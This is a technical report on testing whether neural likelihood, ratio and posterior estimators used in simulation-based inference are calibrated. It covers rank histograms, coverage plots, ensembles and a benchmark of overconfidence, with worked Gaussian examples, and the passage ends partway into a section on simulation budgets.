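# Calibration and coverage checks for neural likelihood and posterior estimators

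## What do these estimators compute, and when are they calibrated?

Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods for estimating which parameter values of a simulator could have produced an observation. A simulator is a program that turns parameter values into synthetic data, and particle physicists, astronomers, epidemiologists and neuroscientists use these methods when a simulator is their best account of a phenomenon. In the current form of the method, researchers run the simulator many times, train a neural network on the results, and then give it the real observation. From the network's output they obtain probabilities for the parameter values. Because nobody can follow how the network arrived at these probabilities, calibration and coverage checks test it on simulated cases where the tester knows the true parameter values, and compare its stated confidence with how often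 it is right.

### A simulator and its missing likelihood

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) works through the example of a falling feather at length. The unknown parameter θ consists of the strength of gravity, g, and a drag coefficient, which sets how strongly the air slows the feather. Given θ, the simulator moves the feather down in short time steps. At each step it computes the drag, updates the feather's speed and height, and turns the feather and shifts the air at random. When the feather lands, the simulator adds a random measurement error to the fall time and returns the result, x. Because of these random effects, two runs with the same θ give different values of x.

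The *prior*, p(θ), describes what the scientist believes about θ before measuring anything, for instance that the logarithm of g is equally likely to lie anywhere between log 0.01 and log 1,000. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed fall time if θ had a given value. (For continuous quantities these are strictly probability densities.) Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of each θ once the data are in:

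p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

Here p(x), the *evidence*, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Delaunoy uses fall times of 4.68, 6.97 and 9.69 seconds from heights of 3, 5 and 7 metres. The resulting posteriors allow gravity and drag to be either both low or both high, which a single best estimate would not show.

Running this simulator is easy. Evaluating its likelihood is not, because countless different histories of tumbling and gusts end in the same fall time, and the likelihood adds up all of them. With z standing for the random events inside a run,

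p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

The integral runs over every possible execution of the program (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019, *The frontier of simulation-based inference*), and a simulation of particles passing through a detector can contain billions of random variables. Sometimes the integral simplifies to a bell curve and ordinary statistics suffices. Even then, researchers may want a network because the remaining calculation is too slow to repeat for thousands of objects or to finish in real time (Thiele, 2026, *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*).

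Before neural networks, one common way to work around the missing likelihood was to draw θ from the prior, simulate data, and keep that θ if the simulated data were close enough to the real data. Cranmer and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of simulations required grows exponentially with the number of measurements in x.

### What the networks learn

This report repeatedly uses an example whose exact posterior is known, so any error in an estimator can be worked out exactly. The parameter θ is drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then a single observation x is drawn from N(θ, 1). The exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). Because the prior and the measurement are equally precise, the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observation, and the posterior variance is half the variance of either. For example, x = 2 gives N(1,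 1/2).

To build the training set for any estimator discussed here, researchers draw θ from the prior, run the simulator at θ to produce x, store the pair (θ, x), and repeat this thousands of times. The pairs follow the joint distribution p(θ) p(x | θ), called the *reference distribution*. The test cases come from the same distribution.

*Neural posterior estimation* (NPE) trains a network that takes x and returns a distribution over θ, written q(θ | x). The network is often a normalizing flow, which turns a bell curve into a more complicated distribution through a series of reversible steps. Its loss is the average of −log q(θ | x) over the stored pairs, so it falls when the network gives high probability to the θ that produced each x. Thiele shows that, with unlimited data, this loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and q. This divergence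 measures mismatch and is zero only when the two are equal, so minimizing the loss fits q to the true posterior. In the Gaussian example, the ideal NPE network returns N(x/2, 1/2).

*Neural likelihood estimation* (NLE) swaps the roles of θ and x, so the network takes θ and returns a distribution over the data x. The loss is the average of −log q(x | θ), and the ideal output in the example is N(θ, 1). To get a posterior, the user multiplies the estimated likelihood by the prior and samples from the product, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability.

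*Neural ratio estimation* (NRE) trains a classifier to estimate the probability d that x was simulated from θ rather than paired with it at random. The loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for binary classification. At its minimum, d/(1 − d) equals p(x | θ)/p(x), the ratio of likelihood to evidence, which is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. In the example, the ideal classifier gives d = 0.70 at θ = 1 and x = 2, so the ratio is 2.33. Multiplying this by the prior density at θ = 1, which is 0.242, gives 0.564, the exact posterior density there.

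The choice among NPE, NLE and NRE is mostly practical. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, report that NPE often produces posterior samples in milliseconds, while NLE and NRE need an extra sampling step, which can take seconds or minutes and can go wrong even when the network is good. However, NLE can train on single observations and then handle any number of independent ones by multiplying their likelihoods.

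Each of these ideal answers assumes unlimited simulations and a network flexible enough to represent the truth, and real projects have neither. Delaunoy lists the usual causes of error as too few simulations for a complicated simulator, too rigid a network, and poor optimisation. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the posterior has the right width.

### One network for all datasets, or one for the dataset in hand

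An estimator is *amortized* if researchers can train it once and then apply it to any new dataset with little further computation. Deistler and colleagues, for example, ran 75,000 simulations of merging black holes as two gravitational-wave detectors would record them. Their trained network then returned a posterior over the two masses for any new signal without further simulation. But Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, warn that accuracy degrades when the process behind the data departs from the training conditions.

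*Sequential* methods concentrate their simulations on one dataset. A first round of simulations gives a rough posterior for the real observation, the next round draws its parameters from that posterior, and so on. This can save many simulations when the data are far more informative than the prior. However, the finished network is reliable only near that one observation, which rules out testing it on hundreds of synthetic datasets drawn from the original prior. Thiele recommends amortized methods for many problems in cosmology for this reason, since simulation-based inference there tends to add only modestly to the results of earlier analyses that used an explicit likelihood. Delaunoy describes a compromise, which is to restrict the prior to a region around the real observation, train a network that is valid throughout that region, and test it there.

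### Calibration is not accuracy

A 95% *credible region* is a set of parameter values to which a posterior assigns 95% probability. Many sets qualify, and *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest, which in the Gaussian example is the interval x/2 ± 1.39. The region can consist of separate pieces. In Deistler and colleagues' simulation of a thrown ball, a distance of 13 metres is compatible with low and high angles, but not with those in between.

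*Expected coverage* is the share of cases, over the reference distribution, in which the region computed from x contains the θ that produced x. An estimator is *calibrated* if its 95% regions contain the true θ 95% of the time, and likewise at other levels. It is *overconfident* if they contain it less often. Hermans and colleagues call an estimator *conservative* when coverage is at least the stated level, so a calibrated estimator is also conservative. These properties are averages over many datasets and don't guarantee anything about a particular one.

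Accuracy is distinct from calibration. One measure of accuracy is *information gain*, which is how much more log probability the estimator assigns to the true θ than the prior does, on average. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For the Gaussian example, a short calculation gives both quantities.

| What the estimator returns | 95% region when x = 2 | Expected coverage | Information gain |
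|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −0.39 to 2.39 | 95% | 0.35 |
| Right centre, standard deviation 20% too small | −0.11 to 2.11 | 88% | 0.29 |
| Right centre, standard deviation halved | 0.31 to 1.69 | 67% | −0.46 |
| Right centre, standard deviation doubled | −1.77 to 3.77 | 99.99% | 0.03 |
| The prior, whatever x is | −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 0 |

The estimator that is 20% too narrow fails on coverage but still provides most of the available information, whereas the one that returns the prior has perfect coverage and provides none. Halving the standard deviation is worse than ignoring the data, at least by this measure, because log probability drops sharply when a narrow posterior misses the true value.

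In the feather example, Delaunoy trained NPE and NRE on the same 10,000 simulations. NPE gave the true parameters a higher average log probability (1.55 against 0.897), so it was closer to the true posterior on average. Yet NPE failed simulation-based calibration (p = 0.000033), which tests how the true value ranks among posterior draws, while NRE passed (p = 0.22). Delaunoy adds that passing does not show that NRE is trustworthy, only that 1,000 test cases and one particular ranking gave no grounds for rejecting it.

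### Why too narrow is usually worse than too wide

Hermans and colleagues argue that a region that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. They draw on Karl Popper's view that theories are never verified and that science progresses by refuting false ones. A region that is too narrow excludes parameter values that the data allow and may send a field in the wrong direction, whereas one that is too wide only fails to exclude some values that it could have. Suppose that θ = 0 means "no effect" and that x = 2. The exact 95% region includes zero, but the region from the estimator with the halved standard deviation excludes it, so a researcher who trusts that estimator would announce a discovery. Measures of distance from the true posterior can miss this difference. Hermans and colleagues show one approximation that is too narrow and another that is too wide, and a classifier finds both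 equally easy to tell from the true posterior.

Delaunoy puts the asymmetry into a decision rule that keeps a theory as long as its probability times the loss from wrongly rejecting it is at least the probability of the alternative times the loss from wrongly keeping it. If the loss from wrongful rejection is twenty times as large, the rule keeps any theory with a probability of at least about 4.8%. For x = 2, the rule keeps the theory that θ is zero or less under the exact posterior, which gives it a probability of 7.9%, but rejects it under the halved estimator, which gives it 0.2%.

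The obvious objection is that a region that is too wide tells the scientist nothing. Hermans and colleagues accept this, which is why they want information gain reported beside coverage. The decision rule makes the objection more precise. Suppose wrongly rejecting the theory is only four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, so that the threshold is 20%. The exact posterior gives the theory a probability of 7.9%, which leads to rejection, but the estimator with the doubled standard deviation gives it 24%, so the theory is kept. This counts caution twice, once in the weighting of the errors and again in the inflated posterior. The argument from Popper therefore does not show that wide posteriors are good in themselves. An accurate posterior, if one were available, would be better than a cautious one however the errors were weighted. The argument is about which way to err when the approximation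 will be wrong anyway, and it seems right for work that aims at refutation.

These questions also apply to proposals in which the "parameter" is a sentence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would express theories in logic or ordinary language and use neural networks to approximate the posterior over them, and it acknowledges that the trained network will not reach the ideal solution. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) describe a small working system in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, which maintains a population of hypotheses in plain language. In one task, the correct hypothesis is that a label is 1 exactly when the digits of the input add up to an even number. A language model reads each hypothesis and predicts the labels, and each wrong prediction makes the hypothesis nineteen times less likely than a correct one would have. Anyone can read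 the hypothesis and redo that arithmetic, but because nobody can trace why the language model predicted those labels from it, the probabilities assigned to hypotheses have to be judged by their record on cases where the answer is known.

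## How do rank tests and coverage tests work?

A tester can learn very little from a single simulated case with a known answer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain why with the same Gaussian example as above. They set θ = 0, suppose a simulated observation of x = 2.1, and give the posterior as N(1.05, 0.5²). The true value is then more than two standard deviations from the centre, so a tester might reject a correct program. A program that greatly overestimates the variance would seem fine, since its wide interval includes zero.

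The argument is sound, but the example gets the standard deviation wrong. The posterior variance is 1/2, so the standard deviation is 0.707, not 0.5, and zero is only about 1.5 standard deviations away. This error makes a good test case because an estimator that returns N(x/2, 0.5²) has the right centre and gives a plausible answer for any single dataset. The error can be detected only by checking the estimator over many datasets.

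### The rank test, step by step

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) builds up that record as follows.

1. Draw a value θ\* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ\* to produce a dataset x.
3. Give x to the estimator and draw M values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the M draws are smaller than θ\*. This count is the *rank* of the true value, a whole number from 0 to M.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are N ranks, and test whether they are uniform, meaning that all M + 1 possible values are equally likely.

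With M = 9, for example, there are ten possible ranks, and each occurs 10% of the time if the posterior is correct. If the simulator has several parameters, the tester ranks each one separately, using the same posterior draws. The tester can also rank any other number computed from the parameters, such as their sum. The number being ranked is called the *test quantity*.

### Why a correct posterior gives uniform ranks

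Steps 1 and 2 draw a pair (θ\*, x) from the joint distribution p(θ) p(x | θ), which equals p(x) p(θ | x) by Bayes' rule. So given x, θ\* is a draw from the exact posterior p(θ | x), as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) points out.

If the estimator is exact, its M draws come independently from that same distribution. The true value and the M draws are then *exchangeable*, which means that swapping any two of them leaves their joint probability unchanged. When someone sorts all M + 1 values, the true value is therefore equally likely to land in any position:

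P(rank = k | x) = 1/(M + 1), for k = 0, 1, …, M

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the ranks are also uniform when pooled across all simulated datasets. The proof does not require a formula for the likelihood or a large M. Ties can occur when parameters are discrete, and Modrák and colleagues handle them by picking a rank at random from the tied positions. A correct posterior gives uniform ranks, but some incorrect posteriors do too.

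Talts and colleagues justified the rank test differently, starting from the fact that exact posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, give back the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that a posterior can satisfy this condition without producing uniform ranks, or the reverse. In the Gaussian example, suppose a bug reverses the sign of the data, so that the estimator returns N(−x/2, 1/2). Over the reference distribution x follows N(0, 2), so the centres −x/2 follow N(0, 1/2). Adding the posterior variance of 1/2 gives N(0, 1), which is exactly the prior. Comparing the averaged posterior with the prior would therefore not reveal the bug. The rank test would, because 28% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and another 28% in the highest.

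### From quantiles to ranks

The rank test is older than neural posterior estimation. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, used it to find bugs in statistical software. For each simulated dataset, they computed the share of posterior draws below the true value. They proved that, for correct software, the distribution of this share approaches uniform as the number of draws grows. They converted each share to a z-score, squared the z-scores, and compared the sum with a chi-square distribution. They squared the z-scores because errors often push the shares about equally towards 0 and 1, which leaves the average z-score near zero. In one trial, they added a bug to a model of grouped data, using the total sample size where the formula required the size of one group. Twenty simulated datasets, with 5,000 posterior draws each,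 were enough to reveal it clearly.

The difficulty is that real runs use a limited number of draws. Simpson (2018) recalls in *better check yo self wreck yo self* that he and his co-authors on the SBC paper had meant to use the 2006 method to compare two statistical packages, but kept getting bad results for models they knew worked. With 100 independent draws, even a correct program places the true value below or above all of them in 2 of every 101 datasets on average. The share of draws below the true value is then exactly 0 or 1, and its z-score is infinite, so a run of 1,000 datasets would contain about 20 infinite terms. Talts and colleagues removed the problem by keeping the rank as a whole number and comparing it with a discrete uniform distribution, which is exact for any number of draws M.

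The draws still have to be independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves in small steps, so neighbouring draws cluster together. The true value then falls outside the cluster too often, which creates spikes at both ends of the rank histogram even when the posterior is right. Talts and colleagues therefore thin the chain, for example by keeping only every tenth draw, until the remaining draws are close to independent. The problem affects likelihood and ratio estimators, which usually need such a chain, but not a typical NPE network, whose draws are already independent.

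### How to read a rank histogram

The shape of the histogram can suggest what is wrong. The table shows the results that an unlimited number of test cases would give in the Gaussian example, with expected coverage in the last two columns.

| What the estimator returns | Ranks in lowest tenth | Ranks in highest tenth | Coverage of 50% region | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 10% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
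| Standard deviation 0.5 instead of 0.707 | 18% | 18% | 37% | 83% |
| Standard deviation 1 instead of 0.707 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 66% | 99.4% |
| Centre too high by 0.35 | 22% | 4% | 45% | 92% |
| Sign of the data reversed | 28% | 28% | 24% | 62% |

A posterior that is too narrow produces a U-shaped rank histogram, because the true value often falls below or above nearly all the draws. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias. When the posterior is too high, most draws exceed the true value, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down from left to right.

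A U shows that the posterior is too narrow for the errors in its centre. Talts and colleagues read it as a sign that the computed posterior is, on average, narrower than the true one, but the estimator with the reversed sign, in the last row of the table, has exactly the right width and still produces a U. A mismatch in the prior can also produce one. In one experiment, Talts and colleagues simulated data with a prior standard deviation of 10, fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, and got a U. The shape therefore narrows down the possible faults but doesn't identify the actual one.

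The number of bars is a compromise. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated datasets per bar and M = 1,023 posterior draws per dataset, because the resulting 1,024 possible ranks divide evenly when the number of bars is a power of two. They also draw a grey band that should contain each bar 99% of the time if the posterior is exact. The band applies to each bar separately, so even with an exact posterior, a histogram with 100 bars will have one bar outside the band on average.

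### Cumulative plots and their bands

The number of bars in a histogram can change the result of a uniformity check. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) plot the same 250 values with 20 bars and then with 50. Every bar stays inside its 95% interval in the first plot, but some fall outside in the second.

They recommend a cumulative plot, which needs no bars. Each rank is divided by M so that it lies between 0 and 1, and the plot shows the share of these scaled ranks at or below each point z. Uniform ranks give a diagonal line, apart from random variation. That variation is hard to see against a steep line, so the usual version subtracts the diagonal, and a calibrated estimator then gives a curve close to zero.

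The band around zero has to account for the whole curve at once. At one fixed z, the number of ranks at or below z follows a binomial distribution, which gives an interval for that point. But a curve has many points, so it is more likely to fall outside the interval at one of them than at any given one. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore simulate many sets of uniform ranks, record each curve's most extreme point, and widen the band until 95% of the curves stay inside it along their whole length. A curve that leaves this band anywhere is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level.

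For the estimator with standard deviation 0.5, the curve rises to about 0.083 near z = 0.12, crosses zero in the middle and falls to about −0.083 near z = 0.88. A posterior that is too wide gives the mirror image, with the dip first. If the centre is too high, the curve stays above zero. With 100 test cases, the standard error near z = 0.12 is about 0.03, so the rise of 0.083 is only about two and a half standard errors and could stay inside the band. With 1,000 cases, the same rise is about eight standard errors and falls well outside the band.

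Talts and colleagues found a real example of this when they tested a fast approximation method, INLA, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulated datasets, every bar of the histogram stayed inside its band, but the cumulative plot showed a small excess of low ranks. They still judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country where it was 0.1%.

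### Expected coverage

A tester can instead ask directly how often credible regions contain the true value. Let R(x) be the smallest region to which the estimated posterior q(θ | x) assigns probability 1 − α. This is also called the *highest-density region*, because every point inside it has a higher density than any point outside. Expected coverage is

coverage(1 − α) = E[ 1{θ\* ∈ R(x)} ]

where the average runs over pairs (θ\*, x) from the reference distribution, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

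In the Gaussian example, the estimator with standard deviation 0.5 gives a 95% interval of x/2 ± 0.98. The true value has a standard deviation of 0.707 around x/2, so the interval extends only 0.98/0.707 = 1.39 true standard deviations to each side and contains the true value 83% of the time. The 50% interval, x/2 ± 0.34, extends 0.48 true standard deviations to each side and contains the true value 37% of the time.

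With many parameters, the region can have a complicated shape, but the tester never has to construct it. For each test pair:

1. Draw M values from q(θ | x).
2. Compute the estimated density q at each draw and at the true value θ\*.
3. Record c, the share of draws with a higher density than θ\*.

The true value lies inside the 95% region when c is below 0.95, apart from sampling error in the draws. The estimated coverage at any level is therefore the share of test pairs with c below that level. One set of simulations gives the coverage at all levels. A *coverage plot* has the stated level on the horizontal axis and the estimated coverage on the vertical axis. The curve for a calibrated estimator follows the diagonal, the curve for an overconfident one falls below it, and the curve for a conservative one lies on or above it. The curve for the estimator with standard deviation 0.5 would pass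 through (50%, 37%) and (95%, 83%).

This procedure is a form of SBC. Steps 2 and 3 rank the true value among the posterior draws, using log q(θ | x) as the test quantity instead of θ, as Deistler and colleagues note. Once x is fixed, log q(θ | x) is an ordinary function of θ, so the proof by exchangeability applies unchanged. The coverage plot is the cumulative plot of those ranks, counted from the top.

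The two test quantities are sensitive to different errors. In the table, the estimator whose centre is too high still has 92% coverage at the 95% level, which looks like a slightly narrow posterior, but its rank histogram is lopsided. Coverage is better at detecting a wrong relation between parameters. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior for two parameters whose true correlation was 0.8. The estimator got each parameter right separately but treated them as independent. The ranks of both parameters looked uniform, but the ranks of their sum and difference soon did not. For the same example, the calculated expected coverage is 58% at the 50% level and 93% at the 95% level, so the coverage plot starts above the diagonal and ends below it. However, the plot would not show that the correlation was the cause. It makes sense to run both tests, especially as they can share posterior draws.

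Steps 2 and 3 require a density, which some newer generative networks cannot easily compute. Random-point tests don't need one because they rank draws by their distance from a randomly chosen point.

### Checking a learned likelihood or ratio

NLE and NRE do not return a posterior directly, so testers usually apply the rank and coverage tests to draws from the posterior they imply. With only a few parameters, a grid can replace the sampling. *Expected coverage*, a tutorial for the Python package LAMPE, uses a grid for an NRE network with two parameters and checks 1,024 test pairs in about three seconds. But a grid with 100 points per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and a trillion for six, so larger problems need Markov chains. If the test then fails, the problem may be the chain rather than the network.

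A ratio estimator also allows a check that needs no posterior draws. The true ratio is r(θ, x) = p(x | θ)/p(x). Hold θ fixed and average the ratio over datasets from the whole reference distribution, which follow p(x):

∫ p(x) r(θ, x) dx = ∫ p(x | θ) dx = 1

The average must be 1 for every θ. If a network has learned the ratio that corresponds to the posterior N(x/2, 0.5²), the average is 1.15 at θ = 0 and 0.59 at θ = 2, so the check exposes the error. But the average is noisy when the data are very informative, because the ratio is then close to zero for most datasets and very large for a few.

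A more serious weakness is that wrong estimators can pass this check. The average ratio at θ equals the averaged posterior at θ divided by the prior, so this is the same comparison that the estimator with the reversed sign passed earlier. That estimator's average ratio is exactly 1 everywhere. A constant ratio of 1, which ignores the data, also passes. An average far from 1 therefore proves that something is wrong, but passing the check is little evidence that the estimator is right.

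A classifier gives a stricter test. If the ratio is right, then r(θ, x) p(x) = p(x | θ), so datasets drawn from p(x) and weighted by the ratio should be indistinguishable from datasets simulated at θ. The tester trains a new classifier to tell the two groups apart. At θ = 1, the estimator with the reversed sign gives weighted datasets that follow N(−1, 1), while the simulated ones follow N(1, 1). A good classifier would identify 84% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. At θ = 0, the estimator with standard deviation 0.5 gives weighted datasets with a variance of 0.67 instead of 1, a difference that takes more data to detect.

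For NLE, the same test needs no weights, because the network can generate datasets at θ for the classifier to compare directly with the simulator's output. In either version, a failure is evidence that the estimate is inaccurate, but a success may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too few examples. The tester also has to repeat the comparison at many values of θ, since a ratio can be accurate at only some of them.

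### What the tests cost, and what software runs by default

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes SBC as *nested simulation*, in which an outer loop generates datasets and an inner loop samples a posterior for each one. The inner loop determines how long the check takes. Deistler and colleagues estimate that reliable results need 1,000 to 10,000 simulations beyond those used for training. An amortized NPE network can process that many datasets in seconds or minutes. In the LAMPE tutorial, an NPE network took about seven seconds to process 1,024 test pairs. Flow matching, which uses a newer kind of network that has to solve a differential equation for each sample, took about ten minutes on the same pairs.

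An amortized likelihood is slower to test. Deistler and colleagues trained one on 200,000 simulated decisions from a model of how people choose between two options. Training took about half an hour, but the rank test took about seven hours because it needed 200 Markov chain runs of about two minutes each.

Sequential methods take more computation to test than amortized ones, because a fair test would have to repeat the entire procedure for each synthetic dataset. If one analysis takes 10,000 simulations, 1,000 test cases take ten million, and the training must also be repeated 1,000 times. An amortized network trained on 10,000 simulations needs only 1,000 more for the test.

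Because the tests are so cheap for amortized networks, some software now includes them in its standard workflow. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, describe a Python package in which one command draws four kinds of plot:

- the training loss, to show whether training has settled
- the cumulative rank plot for each parameter, with its band
- true parameter values against estimated ones
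- the error of each posterior against its *contraction*, which measures how much smaller the posterior variance is than the prior variance

A second command computes numerical versions, including a calibration error and *log gamma*, which is negative when the cumulative curve leaves its 95% band. In a demonstration on a predator-prey model with 10,000 training simulations, all four parameters passed, with log gamma between 2.3 and 4.6. Contraction was about 0.93. Overconfidence raises contraction, so it should be read alongside the rank plot. In the Gaussian example, contraction is 0.5 for the exact posterior and 0.75 for the overconfident estimator with standard deviation 0.5.

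These defaults make testing easy but not thorough. The standard rank plots treat each parameter separately, so they would miss the wrong correlation described above. The user also chooses the number of test cases. The shortest code example in *BayesFlow 2* uses ten, which is enough to demonstrate the command but far too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.5 from one of 0.707. Kühmichel and colleagues themselves say that checking calibration usually takes hundreds of test cases.

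## Are neural estimators overconfident in practice?

In a benchmark study published in its final form in November 2022, Hermans and colleagues measured the expected coverage of seven inference methods on seven simulators and found that every method was overconfident on at least one of them. Later evidence is more mixed. Some neural posteriors are too narrow, others pass every check, and in one careful experiment, too few simulations made the posteriors too wide.

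### The benchmark behind the "trust crisis"

The seven simulators range from an invented problem to expensive models of the sky.

| Simulator | Parameters inferred | Time for 1,000 runs on one core |
|---|---|---|
| SLCP, an invented problem about four random points | 2 | 0.2 seconds |
| Weinberg, a particle collision | 1 | 0.2 seconds |
| M/G/1, a queue of customers | 3 | 0.2 seconds |
| Spatial SIR, an epidemic on a grid | 2 | 9 seconds |
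| Lotka–Volterra, predators and prey | 2 | 19 seconds |
| Gravitational waves from two black holes | 2 | 9 minutes |
| Stellar streams disturbed by dark matter | 1 | 11 hours |

Two of the methods, NPE and NRE, were amortized. Three were sequential versions of NPE, NLE and NRE. The other two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), the older approach that keeps parameter values whose simulated data come close to the real data. Hermans and colleagues ran the methods with eight budgets, doubling from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

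For each amortized method and budget, they trained five networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new test cases, and often on 100,000. For the other methods, they repeated the whole procedure on each of 300 datasets, which required 39 million simulations at the largest budget. Testing took about 200 CPU days on average for an amortized method and about 2,800 for a non-amortized one. For stellar streams, 39 million simulations would take one core 49 years, so the sequential and ABC methods have no results for either astronomy problem. Sequential NLE also ran out of memory on two other problems, so it has results for three.

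Hermans and colleagues drew four conclusions:

- Every method can produce overconfident posteriors, especially with few simulations.
- Amortized methods tend to be more conservative than the others.
- An ensemble, which averages the posteriors of several networks, has higher coverage than its average member, and larger ensembles have higher coverage still.
- Amortized methods use simulations efficiently once the cost of tuning and testing is included.

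The first conclusion establishes that failures exist, but not how common or how large they are. Each method had many chances to fall below the diagonal somewhere, because the study covered several problems, eight simulation budgets and credibility levels from 5% to 95%. The result does refute the idea that some popular method is inherently conservative, which the study set out to test. It also shows that a large budget does not always prevent overconfidence, since some curves stayed below the diagonal even with many simulations.

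Non-neural methods such as ABC can also be overconfident. ABC accepts simulated data that are only close to the observation, which can shift the posterior to the wrong place. In the benchmark, it kept about 1% of the simulations or 100, whichever was more, so running few simulations also left few draws for estimating a credible region.

Hermans and colleagues tested only problems with at most three inferred parameters, because they computed the credible regions on a grid, which is practical only for a few parameters. They expected similar or worse behaviour in higher dimensions but did not test it. They also assumed that the simulator describes reality correctly, so their results concern only computational errors.

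### Learning the noise in a small training set

A network trained on few simulations can *overfit*, meaning that it fits chance features of its training set as if they were real patterns. This puts the centre of the posterior further from the truth on new data. It also makes the posterior narrower, because the network sets the width from its errors on the training cases, and those errors are smaller when it has partly memorized the cases.

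A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose each dataset consists of 20 normally distributed numbers, and the exact posterior is a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of them and whose standard deviation is 1. An NPE estimator of this form has to learn 20 weights and one standard deviation. Minimizing the NPE loss is then ordinary least squares, whose errors have known formulas. With N simulations, the estimated posterior variance averages 1 − 20/N, while the variance of the true parameter around the estimated mean is 1 + 20/(N − 21).

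| Training simulations | Reported standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the error | Coverage of 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 94.5% |

This estimator has the right form and reaches the minimum of its loss, but it is still badly overconfident when simulations are scarce. Its overconfidence depends on the number of simulations relative to how much the network has to learn. A real network has thousands of weights or more, so even a seemingly large number of simulations may be too few.

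The usual way to limit overfitting is to hold back some simulations and stop training when the loss on them stops improving. Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, held back 10% when they trained their comparison networks. The held-back simulations can't also be used for training, and with a budget of 100 there are just ten of them for judging when to stop.

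### How sequential methods can lock in an error

Hermans and colleagues suggest that overconfidence can reinforce itself in sequential methods, because each round's posterior determines where the next round simulates. If an early posterior wrongly gives a region almost no probability, later rounds run few simulations there, and the network lacks the training data that would correct the error. They did not test this possible explanation separately.

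The Gaussian example from earlier sections, with x = 2, shows how the error could persist. The exact posterior is N(1, 1/2). Suppose the first round's estimate has the right mean but half the right standard deviation. Then 95% of the second round's parameters fall between 0.31 and 1.69, although the exact posterior puts 33% of its probability outside that range.

Some sequential methods discard the unlikely region completely. The truncated version that Vetter and colleagues used keeps only the region to which the current estimate assigns 99.9% of the probability. If the estimate is accurate, this removes 0.1% of the exact posterior. For the estimate with the halved standard deviation, it removes 10%, which no later round can recover.

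This is a particular problem because sequential methods are meant for small budgets, where the first round is least reliable. It is also hard to detect. Hermans and colleagues point out that a coverage test repeated on 300 datasets evaluates the training procedure, not the network that a scientist trained for the real observation. With an amortized method, the test evaluates the same network that will produce the result.

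### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

As a remedy for immediate use, Hermans and colleagues recommend training five networks on the same simulations, each from a different random start, and averaging their posteriors. This *deep ensemble* had higher coverage than its average member in all their tests, but some ensembles were still overconfident.

Averaging raises coverage because the networks disagree about where the posterior is centred. Suppose that, in the Gaussian example, each of five networks reports the right standard deviation, 0.707, but misplaces the centre by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One network's 95% region then contains the truth 89% of the time. If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, so the combined centre is more accurate, and the disagreement between the networks widens the combined posterior. Coverage rises to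 about 97%, which is slightly conservative.

If all five networks make the same error, however, combining them neither cancels the error nor widens the intervals, and coverage stays at 89%. Networks trained on the same simulations share any errors those simulations cause. An ensemble therefore helps with errors from random initialization and the course of training, but much less with errors from an unrepresentative training set.

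*Bagging* trains each network in an ensemble on a different random resample of the simulations. Hermans and colleagues were surprised to find that it did not always raise coverage. They tentatively suggest that each network has less to learn from, since a resample of the same size as the original set contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations. Bagging therefore makes the networks disagree more but also makes each of them worse.

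Vetter and colleagues later obtained a similar result for deep ensembles on a standard set of test problems, with budgets from 100 to 100,000 simulations. An ensemble of five NPE networks was better calibrated than single NPE, NLE or NRE networks, but it was no more accurate than a single NPE network when measured by distance from the exact posterior. Their calibration score was the average gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal, which counts conservative and overconfident errors alike, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the ensemble was more cautious.

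### When too few simulations make posteriors wider

A small simulation budget does not always lead to overconfidence. In *Simulation-based inference has its own Dodelson-Schneider effect* (2024; published in *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, 2025), Homer, Friedrich and Gruen found posteriors that were too wide but had acceptable coverage at every budget.

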